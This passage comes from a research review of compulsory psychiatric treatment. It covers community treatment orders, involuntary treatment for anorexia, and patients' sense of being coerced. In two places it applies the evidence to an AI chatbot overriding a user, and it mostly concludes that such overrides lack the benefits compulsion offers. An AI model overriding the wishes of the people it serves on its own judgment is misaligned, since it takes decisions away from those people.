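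Within a year, 59 of 166 patients in the order group and 60 of 167 in the leave group were readmitted to hospital, or 36% of each. The relative risk (one rate divided by the other) is 0.99, or 1.00 after adjustment. Symptoms and everyday functioning were no better with an order. Patients in both groups saw clinicians about twice a month.

OCTET was large enough to detect a fall in readmissions from 48% to 32%, an effect size its planners based on results from North Carolina, but not necessarily a smaller one. Its margin of error ranges from 25% fewer readmissions with an order to 33% more. After three years, 61% of the order group and 68% of the leave group had been readmitted, a difference that favours orders but is still compatible with no effect. By then, 71 of the 165 patients in the leave group had been on an order at some point, which would make any real difference harder to detect.

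Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that 94% of patients were still in contact with services after three years, whichever group they had started in. They suggest that this might be why compulsion added so little, since an order that forces people to keep appointments can't do much for people who would have kept them anyway.

### What the pooled evidence shows

*Compulsory community and involuntary outpatient treatment for people with severe mental disorders* (Kisely, Campbell and O'Reilly, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, combined the three trials. Across 749 patients, the relative risk of readmission within a year was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.16. Taken at face value, this result means that clinicians would need to impose 142 orders to prevent one readmission. Opponents of orders often cite this number, but it is more precise than the data allow. If 40 of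 every 100 voluntary patients return to hospital, the interval covers anything from 7 fewer to 6 more readmissions per 100 patients under orders.

In the two American trials, compulsory treatment orders made no clear difference to whether patients took their medication (relative risk 0.99), were arrested (0.97) or became homeless (0.67, confidence interval 0.39 to 1.15).

In the New York and North Carolina trials combined, patients under orders were 1.36 times as likely to feel coerced (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.89). Adding the OCTET trial lowers the ratio to 1.30 (0.98 to 1.71). The reviewers count this as no clear difference because both intervals just cross 1. Legal compulsion probably does make people feel less free, however. Nobody enforced the orders in the New York trial, which lowers the combined estimate, and Jones reports that in North Carolina alone, patients with orders described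 45% more coercion than patients receiving the same services without one.

The exception to these null results is crime against the patients themselves. In North Carolina, 24% of patients with orders said at the end of the year that they had been the victim of a crime, compared with 42% of those without. The Cochrane estimate is a relative risk of 0.50 (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.80). This would be a substantial benefit, and Swartz and colleagues offer a believable explanation. Patients on longer orders took their medication more consistently, used fewer drugs and got into fewer fights, which would make them less likely to be robbed or assaulted. But this is one outcome among many, from one trial, and it relies on interviews that some patients did not complete. The Cochrane reviewers rate the evidence as low quality and cannot tell whether compulsion or more intensive treatment produced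 the effect.

Many more studies have followed patients on orders without randomising anyone. Barnett, Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Compulsory community treatment to reduce readmission to hospital*, analysed 41 studies of all kinds. Those that compared the same patients before and after an order began showed large improvements, of 0.80 standard deviations for readmission and 2.12 for sticking to treatment (0.8 counts as large). Those that compared patients on orders with different patients over the same period showed no significant effect on readmission, days in hospital or sticking to treatment. Only the use of community services rose, by 0.38 standard deviations.

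The before-and-after improvements are what we would expect even if orders did nothing. Clinicians seek an order when a patient has just had an unusually bad stretch, and most people get somewhat better after one. In the Bellevue trial, for example, the share of all patients with two or more hospital stays fell from 35% in the year before to 21% in the 11 months after, and the fall was statistically significant only among patients without an order. Someone who had followed only the court-order group might well have attributed its improvement to the orders.

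Legislators often justify community treatment orders as a way to prevent violence. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of community treatment orders*, Kisely, Bull and Gill (2025) found 11 studies that compared violence or crime among patients on orders and voluntary patients. None of the pooled effects was significant, and they shrank as the study designs improved. In studies that adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of violence reported by informants were about half as high under orders (odds ratio 0.49, interval 0.22 to 1.05). For arrests and court appearances, the odds ratio was 0.78, and the randomised trials found no difference. For serious crime, the odds ratio was 1.01, but the interval was wide (0.52 to 1.97), so the studies could have missed a large effect in either direction. Kisely and colleagues suggest that much violence comes from drug use,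 past mistreatment and the patient's surroundings, which an order to attend a clinic doesn't address.

### Did the trials test the right thing?

In *Cochrane meta-analysis fuels invalid skepticism about compulsory community treatment effectiveness* (December 2024), Segal and Badran argued that the trials' null results reflect bad research rather than an ineffective intervention. They say the trials enrolled the wrong patients and then let the two groups' treatment become too similar. Returning patients to hospital is one purpose of an order, so they also object to the main outcome, which counts each return as a failure. And they deny that two of the trials were "controlled", because the researchers randomised patients at the start but had little control over what happened to them afterwards.

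Others had made parts of this case before. Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argued that the patients were not the kind who might benefit from the orders and that their psychiatrists probably didn't use them assertively. In a passage quoted in *Community Treatment Orders in Australia in the Context of International Literature*, he suspected that the psychiatrists who volunteered for the trial mostly doubted the value of orders. *Response to Burns*, a reply from the North Carolina researchers, points out that OCTET had no truly voluntary group.

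The OCTET researchers had already answered the complaint that psychiatrists were unassertive. In *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years*, Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016) followed 198 of the trial's patients who had been on orders and found that psychiatrists recalled 40% of them to hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody used the orders. The objection still applies to New York, where the police never came to enforce the orders.

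The New York and English trials found no gain in symptoms or daily life from compulsory orders. If the orders were making patients better by returning them to hospital promptly, some of that improvement should have appeared in these measures. This possibility is a good reason in principle not to treat every readmission as a failure, but OCTET's three-year analysis counted a brief recall as a readmission only if the psychiatrist went on to revoke the order.

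The objection that OCTET lacked a voluntary group is partly right. Including later orders and time in hospital, the leave group spent a median of 102 days of the year under some form of compulsion, compared with 255 days in the order group. Because the trial compared more compulsion with less, it is a weaker test of whether compulsion has any effect, but still a reasonable test of whether five extra months of it have an effect.

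The critics' strongest objection concerns who took part. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians put patients straight on an order without entering them in the trial, especially when the family felt strongly about it, and that nobody can estimate the resulting bias. Patients also had to be capable of consenting, and 91 of the 442 assessed refused. The remaining patients were mostly people whose psychiatrists could accept either result of the randomisation. They resemble the judgment-call cases in Allegheny County, and OCTET likewise provides no evidence about patients whom every psychiatrist would have put on an order.

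Segal and Badran put more trust in observational studies from places that enforce their orders fully. Kisely, Bull and Gill object, with good reason, that an earlier review by Segal, which found that orders reduced violence and crime, did not follow the standard reporting rules for systematic reviews. Neither side is neutral, since Kisely led the Cochrane review and Segal ran several of the observational studies. But even if every criticism of the trials were correct, we would still lack good evidence that orders work, and a legal power over people who have committed no crime needs that evidence.

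### Patients with schizophrenia and similar disorders

Orders may still help some patients. In *Reducing coercion and improving outcomes in community mental health services*, Kisely, Bull and colleagues (2025) describe their study of more than 32,000 people in Queensland, a third of whom had been placed on an order between 2019 and 2022. Overall, orders did not reduce admissions or days in hospital, but they were associated with significant reductions in both among people with non-affective psychosis (schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and drug-induced psychosis). They had no effect for any other diagnosis.

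The Queensland study adjusted for many differences between patients but could not measure family support or how willing people were to engage with services. Kisely and colleagues think the patients on orders may have been more ill than the voluntary ones, so the study could underestimate the benefit in psychosis. In North Carolina too, extended orders were associated with fewer admissions mainly among patients with non-affective psychosis. This is plausibly because treatment for these disorders relies heavily on staying on antipsychotic medication, and a legal order can require a patient to take a tablet or turn up for an injection. An order is less obviously useful for an illness whose treatment depends on the patient talking openly to a therapist.

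Kisely and colleagues write "if CTOs are effective at all" and say the effect seems to be in patients with psychosis. But about 85% of OCTET's patients had schizophrenia, and orders had no measurable benefit for them. The benefit may be too modest for OCTET to have detected, or it may appear only where voluntary patients lose touch with their clinicians, which rarely happened in England. Kisely and colleagues also cite an analysis of Australian and New Zealand studies in which places that used orders less had larger reductions in hospital use. That would make sense if clinicians who use few orders reserve them for the patients most likely to benefit.

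### What compulsion adds to the same treatment

A court order binds the patient, but it also puts pressure on those responsible for treatment. Steadman and colleagues remark that the New York programme "committed the system" at least as much as it committed any patient. Clinics and housing providers that had been reluctant to take these patients became dependable partners. Swartz and colleagues also think an order influences providers as well as patients, by directing them to give that patient priority. This fits Barnett's finding that, in studies with a proper comparison group, only the use of community services rises under orders.

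When patients on orders do better, the extra care may be responsible, and the clinic could have offered that care without a court order. Jones concludes that no study has shown a court order to add anything beyond the better services and closer accountability that come with it. *Response to Burns* disputes this with data from New York State's later programme. Among patients who all had an assertive community treatment team (staff who provide intensive care through home visits), those with a court order did better on hospital outcomes than those without. But patients were not randomly assigned to court orders, and the teams may have worked harder for those whose progress a judge was checking. The American government has awarded about $146 million for such programmes since 2016, but in July 2025 its audit office called the official assessments of their effects inconclusive.

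A compulsory treatment order comes with care services, but a chatbot that overrides a user cannot oblige a clinic to give that user an appointment. If most of the benefit of orders comes from these services, an override without them lacks the part most likely to help.

### Compulsory drug treatment

Studies of compulsory treatment for drug use rarely hold the treatment constant in this way. A 2016 review by Dan Werb and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies to include, on programmes as different as three weeks of inpatient treatment, group sessions in the community, and months in a detention centre. Three found no significant difference from the comparison programme. Two found that compulsion made reoffending worse, and two found improvements in reoffending and drug use after compulsory inpatient treatment. The last two had mixed results and no comparison group. Ten years later,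 the Norwegian review of compulsory admissions for substance use was no more conclusive.

In Malaysia, Martin Wegman and colleagues followed people dependent on opioids after they left either a compulsory detention centre or a voluntary treatment centre. In their 2017 paper, the median time to relapse was 31 days for people leaving detention and 352 days for people leaving voluntary treatment. But the voluntary centres provided methadone, a medication that reduces craving and withdrawal, while the detention centres mostly just confined people. People who choose treatment may also be more ready to stop using opioids. The study is strong evidence against that kind of detention, but it doesn't show how people would have fared if the state had compelled them to take methadone.

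## Compulsory treatment of eating disorders

Unlike the Malaysian detention centres, hospitals that detain patients with anorexia nervosa treat them, mainly with food. People with anorexia intensely fear gaining weight, and they diet, purge or exercise until they are dangerously thin. It is one of the deadliest psychiatric illnesses, and many patients refuse treatment because it would make them gain weight. *A systematic review of the frequency, duration, type and effect of involuntary treatment* (Clausen and Jones, 2014) found that hospitals had treated between 13% and 44% of their inpatients with anorexia involuntarily.

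Anorexia is probably the strongest clinical case for overriding a patient's refusal of treatment. She may die, and starvation impairs thinking, which may be part of why she refuses. Feeding her can at least partly reverse this impairment, so a doctor who does so against her will can hope to return the decision to her once she is better able to make it. Andersen (2007), in *Eating Disorders and Coercion*, compares the principles of medical ethics to a train in which the patient's autonomy returns to the front as she recovers.

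But hunger may not fully explain why patients refuse treatment. *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission* (Guarda, Pinto et al., 2007) calls anorexia "ego-syntonic", meaning that the drive to be thin feels to patients like their own wish, not a symptom. A patient could regain weight, think clearly again and still want to be thin. So we need to know what happens to these patients after treatment and what they come to think of it.

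### Similar weight from a worse start

Nobody has run a randomised trial comparing compulsory with voluntary treatment for eating disorders. *Compulsory treatments in eating disorders* (Atti, Mastellari and colleagues, 2020) combined nine studies from specialist units, with 242 compulsory and 738 voluntary patients. Anorexia was the most common diagnosis among the compulsory patients. They stayed about three weeks longer than the voluntary patients and left at a similar weight.

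The compulsory patients were more ill at admission than the voluntary patients. Their body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) was 0.57 points lower, a difference Atti and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically. The psychiatric differences were clearer. The compulsory patients had more previous hospital stays and higher rates of depression, substance misuse and self-harm in the studies that recorded these.

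The involuntary patients caught up with voluntary patients who had fewer problems, so unwillingness evidently doesn't prevent weight gain, though it may delay it. In the largest of the nine studies, from the University of Iowa, involuntary patients gained an average of 8.5 kg in 58 days and voluntary patients 6.3 kg in 41 days, which is about the same pace. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, involuntary patients gained weight more slowly, taking 113 days to gain roughly what voluntary patients gained in 88.

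Separate evidence also indicates that the treatment works. Clausen and Jones describe a trial in which Daniel Rigaud and colleagues randomly assigned inpatients to normal meals with or without tube feeding. The tube-fed patients gained more weight, binged less often and went longer without a relapse. The trial did not test compulsion, but if feeding helps people who accept it, and unwilling patients gain about as much weight from it, then compulsory feeding probably restores weight in people who would otherwise have stayed dangerously thin.

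That is a narrow success, because the two groups could hardly have differed much in weight at discharge. Clausen and Jones point out that many units keep patients until they reach a target weight, which would hide differences in how well the treatment worked. The target was often modest, too. In four of the six studies that reported weight at discharge, the average patient was still underweight on leaving.

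Patients also don't always keep the weight they gain in treatment. *Treatment outcome in a specialized unit for adults* (2025) followed 80 severely ill patients for a year after they left hospital. They had gained weight and become less depressed during their stay, but partly lost both improvements afterwards, although 87% had received some further treatment in the previous six months.

Selection bias also makes the comparison hard to interpret. It would normally make compulsion look worse, so equal results could conceal a benefit. But doctors may also select patients in a way that makes compulsion look better. Minuti, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) reviewed surveys of mental health professionals and found more support for compulsion early in the illness than in chronic cases, where it is less likely to succeed. If doctors act on this view, the compulsory groups will contain fewer patients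 whom no treatment has helped. The nine studies show little sign of this, since the compulsory patients had been ill for at least as long as the voluntary ones, but the studies measured only a few of the factors that might influence a doctor's decision.

The biggest gap is that everyone in the nine studies received treatment. In Allegheny County, researchers could compare hospitalisation with going home, but these studies compare unwilling and willing patients in the same kind of ward. None followed people who refused treatment and whose doctors let them leave. Atti and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know what would have happened to the compulsory patients without compulsion. Yet they conclude that not forcing patients "does not reduce the probability of a favorable outcome". Their data cannot support that conclusion, because they include no patients who refused treatment and went without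 it.

### Deaths in the years after treatment

Death records would be the best place to look for evidence that compulsion saves lives. In *Compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, Ramsay, Ward and colleagues (1999) compared 81 compulsory patients at the Maudsley with 81 voluntary patients from the same period. An average of 5.7 years after admission, 10 of the 79 compulsory patients they could trace had died, compared with 2 of 78 voluntary patients.

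Ramsay and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. The two groups were about equally underweight on arrival, but 59% of the compulsory patients had a history of self-harm, compared with 33% of the voluntary patients, and 24% had suffered abuse in childhood, compared with 10%. The compulsory patients had also been in hospital more often. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not rule out that compulsion itself did some harm, for instance by putting patients off later treatment.

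Ward, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Follow‐up mortality study of compulsorily treated patients with anorexia nervosa*, traced the same 162 people about 20 years after admission. By then 27 had died, and the two groups' death rates no longer differed significantly. Eating Disorders Review's *Compulsory Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa* (2015) reports that 12 of the deaths came in the first five years and 15 in the following 15 years, and that overall the patients died at 3.1 times the rate expected for similar people in the general population.

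The narrowing of the gap is mildly reassuring, because if compulsion had done patients lifelong harm, the gap should have kept growing. But a difference that is no longer statistically significant may still be real. If the 15 later deaths had split evenly between the groups, the totals would be about 17 and 10, and in a study of this size that difference could still be due to chance. Eating Disorders Review raises the possibility that compulsion might have lowered mortality in the long run, given how ill these patients were. This is possible, but only a comparison with equally ill patients who went untreated could show it.

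Atti and colleagues pooled three sets of results and found no significant difference in mortality between compulsory and voluntary patients, but this finding deserves little weight. Their total of 167 compulsory patients equals 79 from Ramsay's count plus 81 from Ward's and 7 from a small third study, and their total of 163 voluntary patients equals 78 plus 81 plus 4 from the same studies. Ramsay and Ward followed the same Maudsley patients, so the review appears to have counted them twice. It also lists a death rate of 12.3% for both Maudsley groups, although Ramsay and colleagues reported five times as many deaths among the compulsory patients.

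Newer studies have not settled the matter. According to *Involuntary Treatment for Child and Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* (2023), Abry and colleagues found no difference in deaths, readmissions or quality of life between 23 adults treated compulsorily and 25 treated voluntarily. The compulsory patients weighed less at follow-up. But the researchers had followed them for only 2.7 years on average, compared with 5.6 years for the voluntary patients, and with groups this small they could have detected only a very large difference in deaths.

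*Psychiatric and somatic morbidity patterns among patients diagnosed with anorexia nervosa* (Bager, Chatwin and colleagues, 2026) used Denmark's national registers to follow all 9,892 people diagnosed with anorexia in the country's hospitals between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 821 (8.3%) later received some form of involuntary treatment, for anorexia or for another disorder. Patients with a history of personality disorder, self-harm and substance misuse were 4.46 times as likely to receive it as patients with no other diagnosis. Patients whose other illnesses were mainly physical did not have a significantly higher risk.

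Bager and colleagues studied who receives involuntary treatment but did not compare deaths afterwards. Their results make Ramsay's explanation more believable, because self-harm and substance misuse are dangerous in themselves. They also suggest that doctors rarely use compulsion for starvation alone. Patients treated involuntarily tend to have several psychiatric problems, and feeding them treats only one.

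### The argument from later agreement

Regardless of death rates, defenders of compulsion also argue that many patients later say the treatment was right. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. If a patient refused because of her illness, she should change her mind once it lifts, and her later judgment might be a better guide to what she really wants.

To test how quickly patients with eating disorders change their minds about needing to be in hospital, Guarda and colleagues asked 139 patients in an American hospital programme whether they believed they needed to be there, first on admission and again two weeks later. On admission, 46 did not agree that they needed to be in hospital. Two weeks later, 20 of those 46 agreed that they did.

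Recovery from starvation, which Guarda and colleagues mention as one possible reason for these changes of mind, may not be the main one. Patients with bulimia are usually not starved, yet 6 of the 12 doubters with bulimia changed their minds, compared with 14 of the 34 with anorexia. If refeeding were the main cause, we would expect a much lower rate in bulimia, though the numbers are small. Both groups also had two weeks of group therapy and the company of other patients, which may have influenced them at least as much as refeeding.

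The study is also weaker evidence about compulsion than its frequent use in this debate suggests. All the adults were legally voluntary, although many patients enter such programmes under pressure from relatives, doctors or employers. The 35 patients under 18 had the least say, since their parents had admitted them. Only 3 of their 16 doubters changed their minds, compared with 17 of the 30 adult doubters.

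Drop-out probably inflated the rate. Of 299 patients admitted, fewer than half completed both questionnaires. Another 74 completed only one. Their stays averaged 12.5 days, so many had presumably left before the two weeks were up, some perhaps because they still saw no reason to be there.

The patients who stayed may also have agreed because staff were still deciding on their discharge. Guarda and colleagues accept that some may have wanted to please the team or get out sooner. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999) largely avoids this problem because it reports interviews with general psychiatric patients some weeks after they had left two American hospitals. The interviewers were not clinical staff and promised confidentiality. Even so, 33 of 64 patients who had denied needing hospital now said that they had needed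 it, while only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it now said they had not. Pressure from staff therefore can't fully explain why patients come to say they needed treatment.

Few of these patients expressed gratitude, though. They felt just as coerced in retrospect as they had on admission, and their feelings about the experience had not become more positive. The theory depends most on a change of mind among patients who had denied needing to be in hospital and were committed involuntarily, but 61% of them still denied it.

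The largest surveys of involuntary patients in general psychiatry come from Stefan Priebe's research group. The researchers interviewed 2,326 such patients in 11 European countries soon after admission and later asked them whether the admission had been right. After a month, 55% thought it more right than wrong, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% in the Swedish hospital area to 86% in the Italian one, and the patients' diagnoses and symptoms did not explain the variation. Differences in local law, hospitals or how staff treated patients may have mattered, but the researchers did not measure them.

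In a separate study of 22 English hospitals, the group found that a year after admission, only 40% of patients thought it had been justified. Those who were functioning worst when admitted were the most likely to think so, which fits the view that compulsion is easier to defend in clear-cut cases than in judgment calls. In *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011) found that involuntary patients made only limited gains in health and social life over the year.

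Drop-out was also heavy in the English study, where researchers interviewed 396 of 1,570 eligible patients after a year. Of those interviewed, about 160 approved of their admission and about 240 were neutral or disapproved. The views of the other nearly 1,200 patients are unknown. Agreement can also fade with time. Irish researchers re-interviewed 68 involuntary patients after a year, and 60% said their admission had been necessary, down from 72% at the start.

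Patients' approval of their treatment may also depend on how they fared afterwards. Rienecke, Dimitropoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Involuntary treatment*, interviewed 30 adults who had received involuntary treatment for anorexia. Those who were doing well tended to see it as beneficial in retrospect, while those who were still struggling reported negative consequences, including for their relationships, education and work. Perhaps the treatment helped the first group and they recognised it. But people who would have recovered anyway might also look back favourably on their treatment, and people who remained ill might blame it. Rienecke and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and their sample necessarily excluded patients who had died.

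Gardner and colleagues quote a more careful version of the argument from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He argues that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, but that if enough patients come to approve, doctors may have been right not to give the refusal decisive weight. This seems correct, and it makes the approval rate important. With approval at 40% after a year, a doctor who overrides a refusal because "they'll thank me later" would be wrong about that more often than right.

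Patients with anorexia are more united about compulsory treatment when the alternative is death. In interviews by Jacinta Tan and colleagues, which Eating Disorders Review summarises, most thought it was self-evidently right in that situation. Many who had been through it were grateful, and many believed in retrospect that their judgment had suffered at extremely low weights. This is good evidence about emergencies, but we can't infer from it what patients would accept when they are unwell and in no immediate danger.

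### Tube feeding and trust in staff

Tube feeding is the most forceful part of the treatment. Staff pass a thin tube through the patient's nose into the stomach, and they may hold down a patient who resists. Fuller, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Nasogastric tube feeding under physical restraint*, surveyed every mental health inpatient unit in England that might do this, and estimated that 622 patients were fed under restraint in 2020–2021. Their average age was 19. For many, feeding under restraint lasted no more than a week, but the average was 29 weeks, and one patient was fed this way daily for six years.

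One patient interviewed for *Nasogastric tube feeding under restraint* (2023) remembered being "absolutely petrified" as about eight members of staff held her and she screamed at them to stop. She had not been thinking mainly about the calories. Parents and staff said the procedure was emotionally damaging for them too.

Yet some patients are relieved to lose the choice. Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues (2023), in *Living and leaving a life of coercion*, interviewed seven people who had each experienced at least five involuntary treatment events. One said that compulsion had at times spared her an "eternal struggle in my head" over what was right. Another said that when staff took control, her anorexia could allow her to eat because she no longer had the power to refuse. For these patients, compulsion settled an inner conflict that someone who refused treatment wholeheartedly would not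 have.

Patients can also dislike tube feeding but accept that it is necessary. *Psychological Effects of Nasogastric Tube (NGT) in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa* (2024) describes interviews with eight patients on an Australian tube-feeding programme. Seven considered the treatment necessary, and one experienced it as a punishment. How acceptable they found it depended partly on whether staff had told them what to expect and involved them in decisions.

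*The importance of individualised care, good communication and trust* (Fuller, Tan and Nicholls, 2024) reports 36 interviews with patients, parents and clinicians about good practice when a patient refuses tube feeding. The main themes were the three in the title. A small sample of volunteers can't establish that trust improves recovery. But the groups gave strikingly similar answers, and their requests were mostly about how staff behave, not whether they use compulsion at all.

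### When compulsion did well

The favourable results come from places that provided an effective treatment for months. All nine studies in Atti's review took place in specialist eating disorder units, where compulsion kept patients in contact with staff who knew how to restore their weight. The Malaysian centres offered no comparable treatment, and many stays in Allegheny County lasted only a few days. An AI system cannot feed a user with anorexia, so these results support overriding the user only if doing so gets them to someone who can.

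The length of treatment may explain one of the best results for compulsion. Agnes Ayton and colleagues followed 16 British adolescents who had been detained and 34 who were in hospital with their parents' consent. Among the patients the researchers could reach a year after treatment, half of those detained had a good outcome in weight and general functioning, compared with 38% of the others. But the detained group had spent 14 months in treatment and the others 8, which might well explain the difference. The result also rests on only 41 patients, and the comparison group was voluntary only in the sense that a parent had agreed.

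The Maudsley unit treated its 81 compulsory patients without physical force, using neither tube feeding nor restraint, and they still reached the same weight as the voluntary patients. The staff must have persuaded them to eat, and a legal order that stops a patient from leaving may give staff the time to do so. Guarda and colleagues also think a treatment team eventually has to win the patient's cooperation, however the patient was admitted.

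Finally, the treatment needs a reasonable chance of helping the particular patient. Guarda and colleagues support using pressure, but only when the likely benefit to that patient justifies it. They see a stronger case for pressing someone who has avoided treatment for years than for pressing someone who has had many unsuccessful admissions and attempts at refeeding. Both patients may be in equal danger of dying, but there is much less reason to expect that repeating the same treatment will save the second.

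## Feeling coerced and avoiding care afterwards

The interviews about tube feeding suggest that two patients can go through the same compulsory treatment and feel very differently about it. Critics of psychiatric coercion argue that it distresses patients, leaves them worse off, and frightens people out of seeking help or being honest with those who offer it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. For example, an operation can be miserable and still cure the patient, and a treatment can help everyone who gets it while scaring away others who need it.

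### Who feels coerced

Researchers usually measure perceived coercion with the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale. Patients mark five statements about their admission as true or false, such as "I chose to come into the hospital" and "I felt free to do what I wanted about coming to the hospital". The other three concern whose idea it was, how much control the patient had, and whether anyone else had more influence. Each "false" adds a point, and most researchers count a score of 3 or more as high. They need a threshold because even a patient who went to hospital gladly would score a point if going was her doctor's idea.

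*Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* (Rain, Williams and colleagues, 2003) used the scale with 825 American inpatients, 41% of whom scored high. The scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster, with relatively few patients in between.

Legal status is a poor guide to how coerced a patient feels. In an Oxford study, 89% of involuntary patients had high perceived coercion scores, but so did 48% of voluntary patients. The proportion of voluntary patients who feel coerced varies a lot between studies. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) reports 21% across hospitals in 11 European countries. In another British study it was a third, and two-thirds of the voluntary patients were not certain they were free to leave.

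An Irish study helps explain why some voluntary patients feel coerced. In *Service users' perspective of their admission*, O'Donoghue, Roche and colleagues (2016) interviewed 161 patients and used a stricter threshold of 4 points, which 80% of the involuntary patients and 22% of the voluntary patients reached. The voluntary patients who reached it were more likely to have arrived under mental health law and then agreed to stay, or to be on a locked ward. Their consent was legally valid, but they could reasonably doubt that they would have been allowed to go home if they had refused.

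Some involuntary patients also don't feel coerced. *Involuntary admission in Norwegian adult psychiatric hospitals*, a systematic review, includes a study in which only about half of them did. The others may have wanted to be in hospital, or been too relieved to care who made the decision.

Other people can misjudge how coerced a patient feels. O'Donoghue's group also interviewed 66 relatives and other caregivers, who thought the involuntary patients had felt less coerced than the patients reported. The patients were probably not exaggerating for a sympathetic listener or playing coercion down for a doctor, because their answers were the same whether they were randomly assigned to a clinician or to an interviewer with their own experience of mental health problems.

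### Threats, persuasion and being heard

The best evidence on what makes patients feel coerced comes from the MacArthur Coercion Study, in which researchers interviewed people within 48 hours of their admission to a hospital in Virginia or Pennsylvania. *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission* (Lidz, Hoge and colleagues, 1995) analysed 157 of these interviews, 42% of them with involuntary patients. Patients felt less coerced when they reported more *procedural justice*, meaning that they felt respectfully included in a fair process, whatever its result. Interviewers asked patients how much chance they had to speak, how seriously people took what they said, how fair the process was, and how satisfied they were with how people treated them.

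Patients also felt more coerced if they were hospitalized involuntarily or had experienced threats or force. But procedural justice was the only factor associated with perceived coercion at both hospitals and among voluntary and involuntary patients alike.

An obvious problem with this result is that the same person answered both sets of questions. A patient who is furious about being in hospital may say that she had no choice and that nobody listened to her, even if several people did.

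In 1998 the same team published an analysis that partly avoids the problem. For 171 admissions, they combined the patient's account with those of the admitting clinician and, where possible, a relative or friend, and checked the medical records. Coders then judged which of nine kinds of pressure had probably occurred. Legal force, threats, orders and shows of force (such as calling hospital security) were all strongly associated with perceived coercion. Persuasion, the most common pressure, was not, and neither was offering the patient something in return or asking what they wanted. The pressures, together with the patient's race, accounted for 43% of the variation in how coerced patients felt. The researchers suspected that procedural justice explained part of the rest.

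The hospitals differed in how often people also tried gentler methods. In Pennsylvania, 93% of cases involving threats, orders, deception or a show of force also involved persuasion or another mild pressure, compared with 61% in Virginia. Virginia had few such cases, and the researchers did not record which came first. Still, they took the difference as a sign that these patterns depend partly on local custom and can change.

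Patients can also feel fairly or unfairly treated whether or not staff use physical force. In an earlier Irish study, *Physical coercion, perceived pressures and procedural justice in the involuntary admission*, O'Donoghue, Lyne and colleagues (2011) interviewed 81 involuntary patients, over half of whom had been physically coerced. Those patients did not report less procedural justice than the others. It seems possible, then, to hold someone down and still leave them feeling that people listened.

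Staff may not be able to make patients feel less coerced by being fairer to them. Knut Sørgaard tested this on psychiatric wards by having staff draw up treatment plans with patients, review progress regularly, and renegotiate the plans when necessary. This had no effect on perceived coercion. Perhaps the effort came too late, since patients' sense of having been forced may depend mostly on how they got to hospital. But until a trial shows otherwise, the link between procedural justice and perceived coercion may exist partly because contented patients are more likely to say they were treated fairly.

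### Distress and dissatisfaction

Patients' distress depends at least as much on how coerced they felt as on the coercive measures staff recorded. *Coercion and treatment satisfaction among involuntary patients* (Katsakou, Bowers and colleagues, 2010) drew on the Priebe group's study of 22 English hospitals, in which researchers asked 778 involuntary patients how satisfied they were with their treatment, a week after admission and up to a year later. Average satisfaction was between 5.5 and 6.0 out of 10. Patients who had felt less coerced were more satisfied, as were those whose symptoms had improved more, but the coercive measures in their medical records made no difference.

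Part of this link comes from the questionnaires themselves, because one satisfaction item is about whether the patient feels respected, and someone who felt pushed around would naturally score it low. The medical records may also have been incomplete.

Herrera-Imbroda, Carbonel-Aranda and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study about Factors and Outcomes*, studied 111 patients in two Spanish hospitals who had recently been mechanically restrained, medicated against their will, or both. Perceived coercion was above the middle of the range for 27% of patients who had only been medicated, 56% of those who had only been restrained, and 68% of those who had experienced both. Patients who felt more coerced also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and were less satisfied with their treatment, even when compared with others who had undergone the same measures. The researchers did not adjust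 for diagnosis or severity of illness, so some patients may have been more distressed to begin with.

Bad feelings about coercion can last into later stays. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* compares 53 voluntary patients who had been coerced in the past with 87 who had not. The previously coerced patients were less satisfied with some aspects of their current stay and felt more coerced in some respects. These differences remained after adjustment for the patients' health, as rated by both the patients and their carers.

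Feeling coerced may also make patients less likely to decide later that they needed treatment. In *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, among patients who had doubted that they needed hospital, 72% of those who had not felt coerced later said they had needed it, compared with 44% of those who had felt coerced. The comparison included only 63 patients, and those who felt coerced may have been more firmly opposed from the start. But if the effect is real, a heavy-handed admission makes patients less likely to agree later that they needed it, and that agreement is supposed to justify the admission.

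### Symptoms and suicide attempts

Evidence that feeling coerced makes people more ill is much weaker. Kallert and colleagues followed the European involuntary patients whose later opinions Priebe's group reported, along with 764 voluntary patients who had felt coerced. After adjusting for initial symptom severity, they found that involuntary patients who felt coerced improved as much as those who did not, after one month and after three.

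The voluntary patients who felt coerced did slightly worse than the involuntary patients. After a month the gap was 1.4 points on a symptom scale that runs from 24 to 168, and after three months it was 1.0 and no longer statistically significant. Kallert and colleagues suggest that informal pressure might damage a patient's motivation and relationships more than an open legal procedure does, but the gap is tiny. The researchers also left out voluntary patients who did not feel coerced, so they couldn't test whether feeling coerced slows recovery in voluntary patients.

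The most worrying result is that patients who had felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide in the year after discharge. In a 2020 paper, Joshua Jordan and Dale McNiel analysed data on 905 patients from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, another American project, whose interviewers tried to see patients every ten weeks during that year. Of these patients, 168 (19%) attempted suicide. The odds of an attempt were 1.29 times as high for those who had felt coerced (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.54). Two-thirds of the patients had felt coerced by the paper's definition, so the odds ratio implies that roughly 20 in 100 of them attempted suicide, compared with 16 in 100 of the rest.

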